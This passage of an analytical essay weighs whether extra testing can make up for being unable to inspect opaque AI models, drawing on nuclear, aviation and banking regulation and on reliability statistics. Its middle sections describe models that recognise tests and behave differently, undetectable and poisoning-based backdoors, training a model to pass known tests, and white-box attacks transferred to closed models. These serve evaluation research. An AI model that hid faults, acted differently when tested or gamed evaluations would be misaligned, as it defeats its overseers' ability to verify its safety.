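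ONR also asks operators to justify using a computer at all, because its complexity makes safety harder to demonstrate. This puts the burden of justification on the party that chose the harder-to-verify design, as supporters of compensatory treatment recommend. An AI developer subject to the same rule would have to explain why it needed an opaque architecture before discussing how many tests to run on it.

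### Machine learning in aircraft

ONR wrote its guide mainly for software that engineers write line by line. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has had to deal with systems that learn from data. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA set out what it expects from companies seeking approval for such systems. The paper is early guidance and is not yet binding.

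EASA asks applicants to open the "AI black box" as far as practicable. They have to show that the training data is suitable, that the model works on data it hasn't seen before, and that the people who need explanations of its outputs can get them. But EASA expects that applicants sometimes won't be able to open it far enough. After planning the rest of their work, they have to decide whether they have covered the objectives on explanation and learning. If gaps remain, they must add a further layer of protection, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation.

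The extra layer has to match the remaining risk and uncertainty. An applicant is more likely to need it if the system has more autonomy or performs a more critical function. EASA's examples include a monitor that checks the model's outputs in real time and, if something goes wrong, disables the AI-based system and hands over to a conventional backup. Another is a switch that lets the user turn the function off. Applicants may also have to show that the protection is sufficiently independent of the machine-learning component, so that one failure doesn't disable both.

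Most of this compensation reduces reliance on the model and adds little evidence about it. A pilot with a conventional backup can survive a bad output, but the backup provides no evidence of how often the model will produce one. In-service experience could provide that evidence, and EASA includes it among the factors an applicant should consider.

EASA also lets the extra layer compensate only for gaps in explanation and in the assurance of the learning process, not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or the ethical assessment. An applicant who hasn't worked out which failures would be dangerous can't make up for that by adding a monitor.

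EASA also limits how critical machine-learning components can be. Aviation engineers grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For models trained on labelled examples, EASA said it would initially refuse applications with machine-learning items at levels A or B. For models trained on unlabelled data, it would initially accept items only at level D. EASA explained that it had little operating experience with its guidance and that ways of meeting some objectives at the highest levels were not yet available. It intends to revisit the limits as it gains experience.

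EASA is still developing the guidance. It opened a consultation on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, and its proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). This is staged use, because experience from those areas could later support wider approval. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) and took comments until August. The new issue covers more techniques and more autonomous systems.

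In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) argued that the effort spent on assurance should match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. If people fully and independently verify everything an AI tool produces, the tool itself may not need to be qualified. This limits the argument for testing opaque models more. An opaque model that suggests designs for engineers to check might need no more tests than a readable one, because the engineers' checks supply the evidence. The extra testing is necessary when someone acts on the output without checking it.

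### Vendors' models in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate credit losses, detect fraud and set prices, and they buy many of them from vendors who keep the workings secret. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of using such models. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who could identify a model's limitations and produce changes. Reviewers cannot easily be informed about a model when the vendor withholds its code. Under the guidance, banks might have to compensate by relying more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how the outputs respond, and on benchmarking against other models.

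On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

The new document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps much of the reasoning. It treats more complex models as riskier and recommends testing complex and consequential models more rigorously. If a bank can't practically examine a model's theoretical construction, it may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. If a vendor withholds its code, data or methods, the bank should still try to understand the model's design and development data. It should also compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes and keep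 monitoring the model.

Comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes gives strong evidence when outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. A bank that uses an opaque model to detect card fraud can learn within weeks how many frauds the model missed. But it may wait years to find out how many thirty-year mortgages will default in a recession, and if the economy has been growing since the vendor built the mortgage model, the monitoring data won't include a recession.

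The bank guidance also covers cases where an urgent need leaves no time for the usual validation before a model is used. In those cases, the agencies suggest measures such as limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

The guidance is a weak precedent for refusing to let extra testing compensate for opacity. It sets no level of risk above which a bank must not use a model it can't examine. A bank that ignores the guidance won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly, and left banks to choose suitable controls for it. The guidance therefore doesn't cover language models, where the question of opacity is now most pressing.

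### Systems that do not react to being tested

None of these precedents proves that compensation works. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no robust evidence on how well safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Such evidence would be hard to find for the most dangerous systems, because serious failures are rare under any regime.

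A more specific objection is that these industries compensate for systems that engineers have specified and that don't react to being tested. The designers of a reactor protection system write down what it must do, so testers can check every function on the list. ONR also expects statistical tests to resemble real demands, to start from the same system state, and not to influence one another. A general-purpose language model has no complete list of functions, and it may behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. If it does, its tests could fail ONR's conditions, and running more of them wouldn't fix the problem.

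The aviation precedent is closer to the case of language models than the nuclear precedent is. EASA recognises that engineers may not be able to specify a learned system's behaviour fully through requirements, and it still allows applicants to compensate for what they can't explain. But it also expects them to define the conditions in which the system will operate, and there is little reason to think that a network trained to recognise runways would perform better because it was being inspected.

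Supporters of compensatory treatment can reply that their principle is about evidence and applies to any system, including a reactor's software, a credit model or a language model. If inspection would have lowered the estimated probability of a fault, evaluators who can't inspect should keep the higher estimate until they find other evidence against the fault. Whether a system has a specification or can recognise a test affects how much evidence each test provides, but not whether the missing evidence needs replacing.

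This reply preserves the principle but may leave a regulator with fewer ways to apply it. If a faulty language model passes every test as reliably as a sound one, a clean record can't help evaluators tell which one they have. Model B's 10% chance of a fault would still be 10% after it passed a million tests. A different kind of test would help only if the faulty model behaved differently in it, and a wider margin would help only if the test scores were related to what the model could do. Restricting the model's use would still reduce the harm it could cause, whether or not the tests had found anything.

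## The case that testing cannot replace inspection

Some people argue that no amount of testing can make up for missing inspection. Testing samples a model's behaviour, while inspection, when it works, gives evidence about why the model behaves that way, and therefore about how it would behave on inputs nobody has tried.

Testing is difficult partly because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> different five-word prompts. Trying them all at a billion prompts a second would take around ten million years, and real prompts often run to thousands of words.

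### What evaluators miss without access

Casper and colleagues first stated this position in full in 2024. They argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Tests can prove that a failure exists, but not that there are none.

Tests can still be very informative if they resemble real use. An AI evaluator can then put an upper bound on how often a model fails, as nuclear engineers do with statistical testing. This reasoning fails if an attacker chooses the inputs, if use after release differs from the tests, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

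Black-box testers can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. If it was the filter, someone who later obtains the model without it could get the dangerous answer. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw.

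With white-box access, an evaluator can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure, instead of guessing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models at the time, by using the internals of open models, and then tried the attacks on these closed models. An evaluator who can train a model a little further can also check whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

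These methods all end in a test. They make testing more productive, but an evaluator without access might in principle find the same failures by searching longer. Another of Casper and colleagues' examples comes closer to a claim about causes. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model panders to its users' politics. Without access to the model's internals, the auditor can only compare the answers it gives to users who present themselves as conservative or liberal, but with access they can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do this, the model probably can't tailor its answers to the user's politics, even in conversations that nobody tested. In practice the auditor knows only that the classifiers they tried have failed, so the strength of this evidence depends on how good those classifiers were.

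Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, took part in this work. It argues in its summary of the paper by Casper and colleagues that seeing a model do the right thing gives less assurance than also knowing that it does so for the right reason.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the current version of the argument. It accepts black-box tests as a first check and focuses on loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Because models increasingly recognise tests, sometimes without mentioning it in their chain of thought, Apollo Research argues that evaluators who see only outputs may soon be unable to support rigorous claims about this risk. It asks developers to give outside evaluators the raw chain of thought, the activations, versions with fewer safety restrictions, and the ability to fine-tune (train the model further).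 Some developers can suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test, and Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do this too.

Apollo Research works with developers on evaluations before release, so it would benefit from wider access. Most of the access it asks for would make tests work better. An evaluator who suppresses a model's recognition of a test still has to run the test and watch what the model does. The claim that testing needs help from inspection is weaker, and easier to defend, than the claim that inspection can do something testing never could.

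Inspection needs testing as well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and its results match how the system would behave in practice. The second reason holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. But someone who explains a model's internals without checking the explanation against the model's outputs has little reason to trust the explanation.

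### A fault that no efficient test can detect

The theoretical support for the third position comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor, a hidden fault that only the holder of a secret key can set off. It could then charge applicants to learn how to change a few insignificant digits of the amount they request to get the loan approved. The bank would test the model on past applications and find it as accurate as the company had promised.

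Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the bank may be unable to find out by testing. Their theorem assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do exist, then whatever method an honest trainer would use to produce a classifier, a dishonest trainer can produce one with a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying it. No such algorithm could find even one input on which the models with and without the backdoor give different answers. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and with a long enough key this includes any testing that anyone could carry out in practice. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

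Extra tests are useless against such a fault, because a model with the backdoor is practically certain to pass them. The bank's tests still support the claim that the model makes few mistakes on ordinary applications, since these almost never set off the backdoor by accident, but they can't support the claim that nobody can make it approve a bad loan at will. For a model that controls something valuable, the bank or its regulator needs confidence in both claims.

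Someone who examines the weights might do better than the bank, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from such a person. Even with the weights, nobody could efficiently find an input that triggers it, but an inspector might notice something in the model that has no legitimate purpose. This is the best theoretical case for the third position, because inspection might reveal a fault that no feasible amount of testing could.

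The same paper's second result counts against inspection. For two simple kinds of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with all the weights and training data. The trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. One proof assumes certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that also underlies encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other assumes it is hard to find a tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

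Both kinds of network have one hidden layer with random weights, and only the output layer learns, so neither resembles a frontier model. Developers of large networks repeatedly adjust weights throughout the network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind would survive that. Still, anyone who cites their first theorem against testing must also accept their second, which rules out a general guarantee that full access will reveal every fault.

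Evidence about how the company trained the model could help where neither testing nor inspection does. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm with them. This takes considerably more computation than honest training alone, and it works better when the company only provides computing power than when it is hired for its expertise. The bank could also add random noise to every input, which protects against backdoors triggered by small enough changes to the input. But too much noise makes the model less accurate, and a company that knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor to withstand it.

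### Faults that nobody planted

Goldwasser and colleagues assume a malicious builder who modifies the model directly or tampers with its random numbers. Evaluators of frontier models often worry more about faults that arise in training and that the developer did not intend. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines whether a fault that enters through training data can be hidden equally well.

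Kaneko considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker relies on training to teach the model a rule for which inputs should set off the fault. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker's secret rule determined which lists should trigger a fixed response. In the easy version, the rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version,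 the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Neither the attacked models nor the defenders did better than guessing on new lists, although the models had memorised most of their training examples.

Hidden faults can still be hard to find. Kaneko gives the defender representative examples of inputs that trigger the fault, and notes that white-box access alone doesn't provide them. An evaluator searching for an unknown fault starts without any such examples. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing tool to search the attacked model's internals for likely triggers, then labelled the resulting inputs by the model's behaviour. This worked as well as having the correct labels when the trigger was one or two strings of text, but when ten strings had to appear together, most runs failed to recover the trigger rule with 10,000 examples.

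Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem is therefore weak evidence that an honestly built frontier model contains an undetectable fault. Kaneko's argument doesn't cover everything that can go wrong in training, but an accidental fault seems more likely to be rare or hard to trigger than to be hidden by cryptography, so more testing or a better search could find it. The theorem matters much more to someone who doesn't trust the supplier, such as a government buying a model from a company that a rival state might control.

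### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Even if tests would eventually find a fault, understanding the model might greatly reduce the work of checking it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this reduction in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), each with a single layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check every one.

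Running such a model on every input can prove how accurate it is, even if no one understands how it works. Gross and colleagues also worked out how the models do the task. Each attends far more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They used this explanation to write shorter proofs, which still guarantee a minimum accuracy but require a computer to check fewer cases.

| Proof | What it uses | Calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
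|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | Nothing about the internals | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Intermediate | The model's division into three parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short | Most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The intermediate proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the exhaustive one because the computer has to check only certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers in them. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model of this design gets those lists right, it must also get the more varied lists that combine them right.

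The short proof saves more by replacing parts of the network with approximations. To keep the guarantee valid, it must assume that the errors in those approximations do as much harm as possible. Suppose two parts of a network each shift a score by up to 1 point, but always in opposite directions, so that they cancel out and can be ignored. Someone who doesn't know this must allow for a shift of 2 points, and may be unable to guarantee an answer that is in fact always correct.

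Better understanding of a model gives a stronger guarantee for the same amount of computation. When Gross and colleagues left out one technique based on how the model's parts behave, the short proof's guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of a model's internals, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. An evaluator could use these grades to avoid trusting a plausible but wrong explanation.

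Ordinary testing, though, would have given a better estimate of average accuracy than the short proofs. An evaluator who ran one of these models on 10,000 random lists would expect about eight errors, and could estimate its accuracy to within roughly 0.06 percentage points with 95% confidence. The intermediate proof guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%. On average it leaves almost 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong. But the proof gives certainty about every input it covers, which no random sample can do.

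The method is a long way from working on a frontier model. Gross and colleagues found that even in a single layer, small approximation errors could build up, under worst-case assumptions, until the guarantee was worthless. A large model has many layers, and some of their computations may have no short explanation. A proof also needs a formal definition of success, and nobody has one for "never helps a user do serious harm" comparable to the one for "picks the largest number".

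### Estimating rare outputs from a model's structure

Gross and colleagues suggest that assumptions about typical errors might work where worst-case assumptions fail. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, is developing methods of this kind to estimate from a model's structure how often it will do something very rare, without waiting for this to happen in tests.

Such estimates matter because large-scale use can make a low-probability event certain to happen eventually, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. Suppose a model gives a dangerous output once in a billion uses. An evaluator who runs it 65,536 times has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of seeing that output. If the model answers a billion requests a day, it will produce the output about once a day.

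Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how often a language model produces a chosen token when fed random text, using only 65,536 runs. They tested models with one, two and four layers on various kinds of text. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To measure these rates, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text.

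Wu and Hilton had the most success with importance sampling. They used the model's internal calculations to find inputs more likely to produce the rare token, tested those more often, and then corrected for having favoured them. If they tested an input 1,000 times as often as it would occur naturally, for example, each occurrence of the token on that input would count for one-thousandth. In their other approach, they recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to them, and calculated how often the values would become extreme enough to produce the token. This was less accurate, though both approaches beat plain sampling.

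Importance sampling, the better method, was therefore still a kind of testing that uses the model's internals to choose inputs. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other method because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output. If no search can find one, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero, as a black-box test would. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that this often happens for the rarest outputs. The paper also finds that the other method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats parts of the model's internal state as independent when they aren't.

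In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center reported a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, how the network's weights change it. They track averages, how values vary together, and some finer details. In theory, for a network with a fixed number of layers, each *n* units wide, the best version needs about *n* times less computation than sampling to reach a small target error, once *n* is large enough.

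In tests on networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when they had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. With enough computation to run 5,695 samples of a four-layer network, an evaluator who relies on sampling would do better to guess zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. With roughly the same amount of computation, Wu and colleagues' method had an error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer. The method therefore provides what the third position requires, which is information from the weights that random tests using as much computation would almost certainly miss.

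But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training adds structure that the method doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues think that handling it will probably require a record of how the network developed during training. The method also requires a formal description of the inputs, which nobody has for the requests people send to a chatbot. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, given a record of training, a method based on a network's structure could match any other way of estimating its behaviour. Developers can't yet use this approach to show that a frontier model is safe, but a future evaluator might need their training records, which is a reason to keep them.

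### Finding the worst case in a simple model

A random sample can show how a model usually behaves and still miss the one combination of inputs on which it behaves worst. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, show that for some simple models an evaluator can find that combination exactly. They compare the model *f* with a reference model *f*<sub>0</sub> that people already consider safe, such as an established credit score or an approved version of a medical device. The maximum deviation is then

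max<sub>*x* ∈ *C*</sub> *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)),

where *D* measures how far apart the two outputs are and *C* is the set of inputs the model might conceivably meet. *C* includes very unlikely cases, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, whom a random sample of patients would almost never contain.

Finding the greatest disagreement between two models is easy if both are decision trees, which use a series of simple conditions to sort inputs into groups, each with a fixed output. If one tree has 100 groups and the other has 50, an evaluator needs at most 5,000 comparisons, even if the number of possible inputs is infinite.

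It is also easy for models that add up a separate score for each feature. Suppose a lending model scores 20 features, each with 10 possible values, and the reference is a fixed score. There are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, but the evaluator only has to look at 200 individual scores, because adding each feature's highest score gives the highest total, and adding each feature's lowest score gives the lowest. If the features interact, the evaluator can't treat them separately.

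For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues could still calculate useful limits on the deviation. For neural networks they had only general black-box search, and they left more specialised methods to future work. So the model's simple structure makes the search easy, and publishing a neural network's weights wouldn't provide that simplicity. Wei and colleagues also don't treat a large deviation as proof of danger, since the new model may have learned something useful that the reference lacks. They would have an expert look at the inputs where the two models disagree most.

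A frontier language model has no reference model that everyone accepts as safe, and nobody can list all its possible inputs in a form that makes this search practical. The result is more useful for deciding which parts of a larger system need to be simple. A bank could let an opaque model recommend loans and use a small decision tree, based on the application, to decide which recommendations a person must review. An evaluator could check the tree's worst case exactly, but the bank would still need other evidence about any recommendation the tree did not send for review.

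## How much confidence extra tests can buy

Evaluators who can't see inside a model can still run it as often as their budget allows. The confidence they gain depends on how often a fault would show up in a test and how much reason they had to trust the model beforehand.

### The clean-test rule

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, it passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same expression. To claim with confidence *c* that the failure rate is below *p*, an evaluator needs enough clean tests that a model failing at rate *p* would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − *c*:

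(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 1 − *c*, which gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*).

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* tests with no failures. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 such tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

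The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the evaluator believed before testing, so it can differ from *c*. The two are nearly equal for an evaluator who starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. On that assumption, 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 4,602 clean tests, an example from Bishop and colleagues, and the formula above gives 4,603. But this evaluator starts out very distrustful, seeing only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. An evaluator with good reason to think better of the model can reach the same confidence with fewer tests.

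The rule assumes that the evaluator draws the tests at random from real use, that the tests are independent, that the scoring is always right, and that the model doesn't change. If an automatic grader detects only 80% of failures, the evaluator needs about 37,400 tests instead of 30,000. If the 30,000 tests are 300 questions, each reworded in 100 ways, and the model passes or fails all versions of a question together, the evaluator has effectively run only 300 tests. That is enough to claim only that the model fails in fewer than about 1 in 100 uses.

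Developers often break the last assumption by changing the model after a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it might be. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix other than running the new version for a long time without a failure.

If the developer doesn't change the model, the evaluator can tolerate a failure and run more tests. With one failure, it takes about 47,400 tests to establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But according to *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007), any failure during testing would be unacceptable in British nuclear power, whatever the statistics implied.

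### What inspection is worth in tests

The same arithmetic gives the number of extra tests needed to make up for missing inspection. In the earlier example, the inspected Model A had a 1% chance of a hidden fault and the opaque Model B a 10% chance, and the fault showed in 1 test in 1,000. A faulty model therefore has a 0.999 chance of passing each test, while a sound one always passes, so each clean test multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.999.

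A's odds of having the fault start at 1 to 99. B's start at 1 to 9, 11 times as high. To bring its odds down to A's, B has to pass *m* extra tests, where 0.999<sup>*m*</sup> = 1/11. This gives *m* = ln(11)/0.001, or about 2,400.

| Confidence that the fault is absent | How often the fault shows | Clean tests for A | Clean tests for B | Extra tests for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,311 | 4,708 | 2,397 |
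| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000 | 9,216 | 11,613 | 2,397 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.31 million | 4.71 million | 2.40 million |

B needs the same number of extra tests whatever level of confidence the regulator requires. At 99.9% confidence, they roughly double the testing, but at 99.9999% they add only about a quarter. Compensating for opacity therefore takes a smaller proportional increase in testing when the standard is stricter.

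The number of extra tests B needs depends far more on how rarely the fault shows than on how good the inspection of A was. If inspectors had cut A's odds of a fault to one 110th of B's, instead of one 11th, B would need about 4,700 extra tests instead of 2,400. But a fault that shows 1,000 times less often takes 1,000 times as many extra tests. At £1 per test, replacing the original inspection would cost B's developer £2,400 for the more common fault and £2.4 million for the rarer one.

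A model that fails once in a million uses still meets the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. An evaluator needs the extra 2.4 million tests only if the claim is stricter, perhaps because a single failure would be a disaster or because people will use the model billions of times.

In practice, nobody knows how often an undiscovered fault would show. Suppose B's 10% chance of a fault is really a 5% chance of one that shows once in 1,000 tests and a 5% chance of one that shows once in a million. After 10,000 clean tests, the evaluator can practically rule out the more frequent fault, and confidence that B is free of both rises from 90% to 94.8%. Another 90,000 clean tests raise it only to 95.2%. The early tests take little effort and are informative, which could lead a developer to expect too much from later ones.

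### Why testing runs out

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models, in software for aircraft and reactors. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*),

which gives the even odds mentioned earlier when *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>. An observer who has some reason to trust the system starts with a credit of *b* hours, and in the simplest version of their model the chance becomes

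(*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub>) / (*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

To have even odds of another million hours without failure after a thousand hours of failure-free testing, the observer must start with confidence equivalent to 999,000 hours of such testing. The test contributes a thousandth of the total, so nearly all the confidence comes from the observer's prior belief. Inspection is one of the few things that could justify such a belief.

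A good record from the same developer justifies much less confidence. If all *n* systems built with a method have been reliable enough, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next system will be too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that chance is 90%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the next system may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter. They find that combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

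For the most demanding requirements, running tests on more computers doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see a single failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability at these levels.

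Butler and Finelli also identify an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives only one input a month and engineers can test an input every tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 16 days, compared with over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. A regulator who allows a certain number of failures per year can therefore accept extra tests more readily for an opaque model that people use occasionally than for one that answers millions of requests a day.

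More generally, to be 95% confident that a model will fail less than once in a given amount of use, a developer needs to test it for about three times that amount. If a chatbot answers a billion requests a day, its developer would need three years' worth of requests, or about 1.1 trillion tests, to show that it will give less than one dangerous answer a year.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar argument about driverless cars in 2016. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse than 10 per billion, its maker would need 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take over 11 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need more than a century to show that the cars are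 ten times safer, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the public might demand cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer. The maker would also have to leave the software unchanged throughout the test.

Repairing the faults that testing finds improves reliability quickly at first, but the benefit diminishes. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a military-style command and control system, which engineers repaired after each failure. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units, nearly 12 times as long, but the estimated average time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the system less.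 In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping that gets around this problem. An aircraft system may have to run for a billion hours over the life of a fleet, but in the first year only a few aircraft will carry it, for perhaps 100,000 hours. Engineers who have examined the design can count on the tenfold gain described earlier, so 10,000 hours of testing is enough for the first year. That year's operating record then supports confidence in the system for the next year, when more aircraft are flying.

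Bloomfield and Rushby report that the car-safety researcher Philip Koopman rejects bootstrapping from tests and accumulated experience alone, but accepts it when there is justified confidence to begin with. They also concede that early users bear more risk than later ones. Both are problems for an opaque model. Its evaluators start with less confidence, and a popular chatbot may reach millions of people within weeks, before it has much of a track record.

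### The least favourable starting point

All these calculations need a prior belief, and experts find it hard to state one in full. An assessor may say "I'm 90% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses" but not know how to divide the remaining 10% among the higher failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference handles this by finding the complete set of beliefs that fits what the assessor has said and gives the worst result.

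Let *y* be the claimed failure rate and *x* the assessor's doubt about it. Before any tests, the worst case is that the system fails every time if the claim is false, which gives the very harsh formula described earlier. Once the system has passed even one test, that case is impossible. Bishop and colleagues prove that after *n* clean tests the worst case puts all the doubt at a single failure rate *z*. The chance of failure at the next use is then

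[*y*(1 − *y*)<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)<sup>*n*</sup>*x*] / [(1 − *y*)<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)<sup>*n*</sup>*x*],

with *z* chosen to make the result as large as possible. If *z* were high, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault. If it were barely above *y*, the fault would do little extra harm. The worst value lies between, at a rate that is high enough to matter and low enough to have escaped notice so far.

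Tests without a failure quickly lower the failure rate an assessor must assume. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Before testing, the assessor must assume a failure rate of about 1 in 95. After 50 tests without a failure, that rate falls to about 1 in 1,750.

Applied to A and B, with 99% and 90% prior confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these worst-case chances of failure at the next use:

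| Clean tests | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,640 | 1 in 7,180 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9,960 | 1 in 9,620 |

To match A's result after 1,000 tests, B needs about 10,600. The simpler calculation, which assumes a fault that always shows once in 1,000 tests, gives about 3,400. Under the conservative method, the evaluator can't assume a fixed rate. As B passes more tests, the worst case becomes a rarer fault, which the tests are less able to expose. B therefore needs roughly eleven times as many tests as A, rather than a fixed number more. A regulator might still decide the remaining difference is too small to justify the expense, since 1,000 tests bring both models fairly close to 1 in 10,000.

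Neither model's worst-case failure rate can fall below 1 in 10,000, however many tests the model passes. The assessor has said only that the failure rate is probably below that figure, so in the worst case it is exactly that figure. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that most experts would find this too pessimistic after a very long clean record. An assessor can remove the limit by giving some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. With enough clean tests, the worst-case failure rate then falls towards zero.

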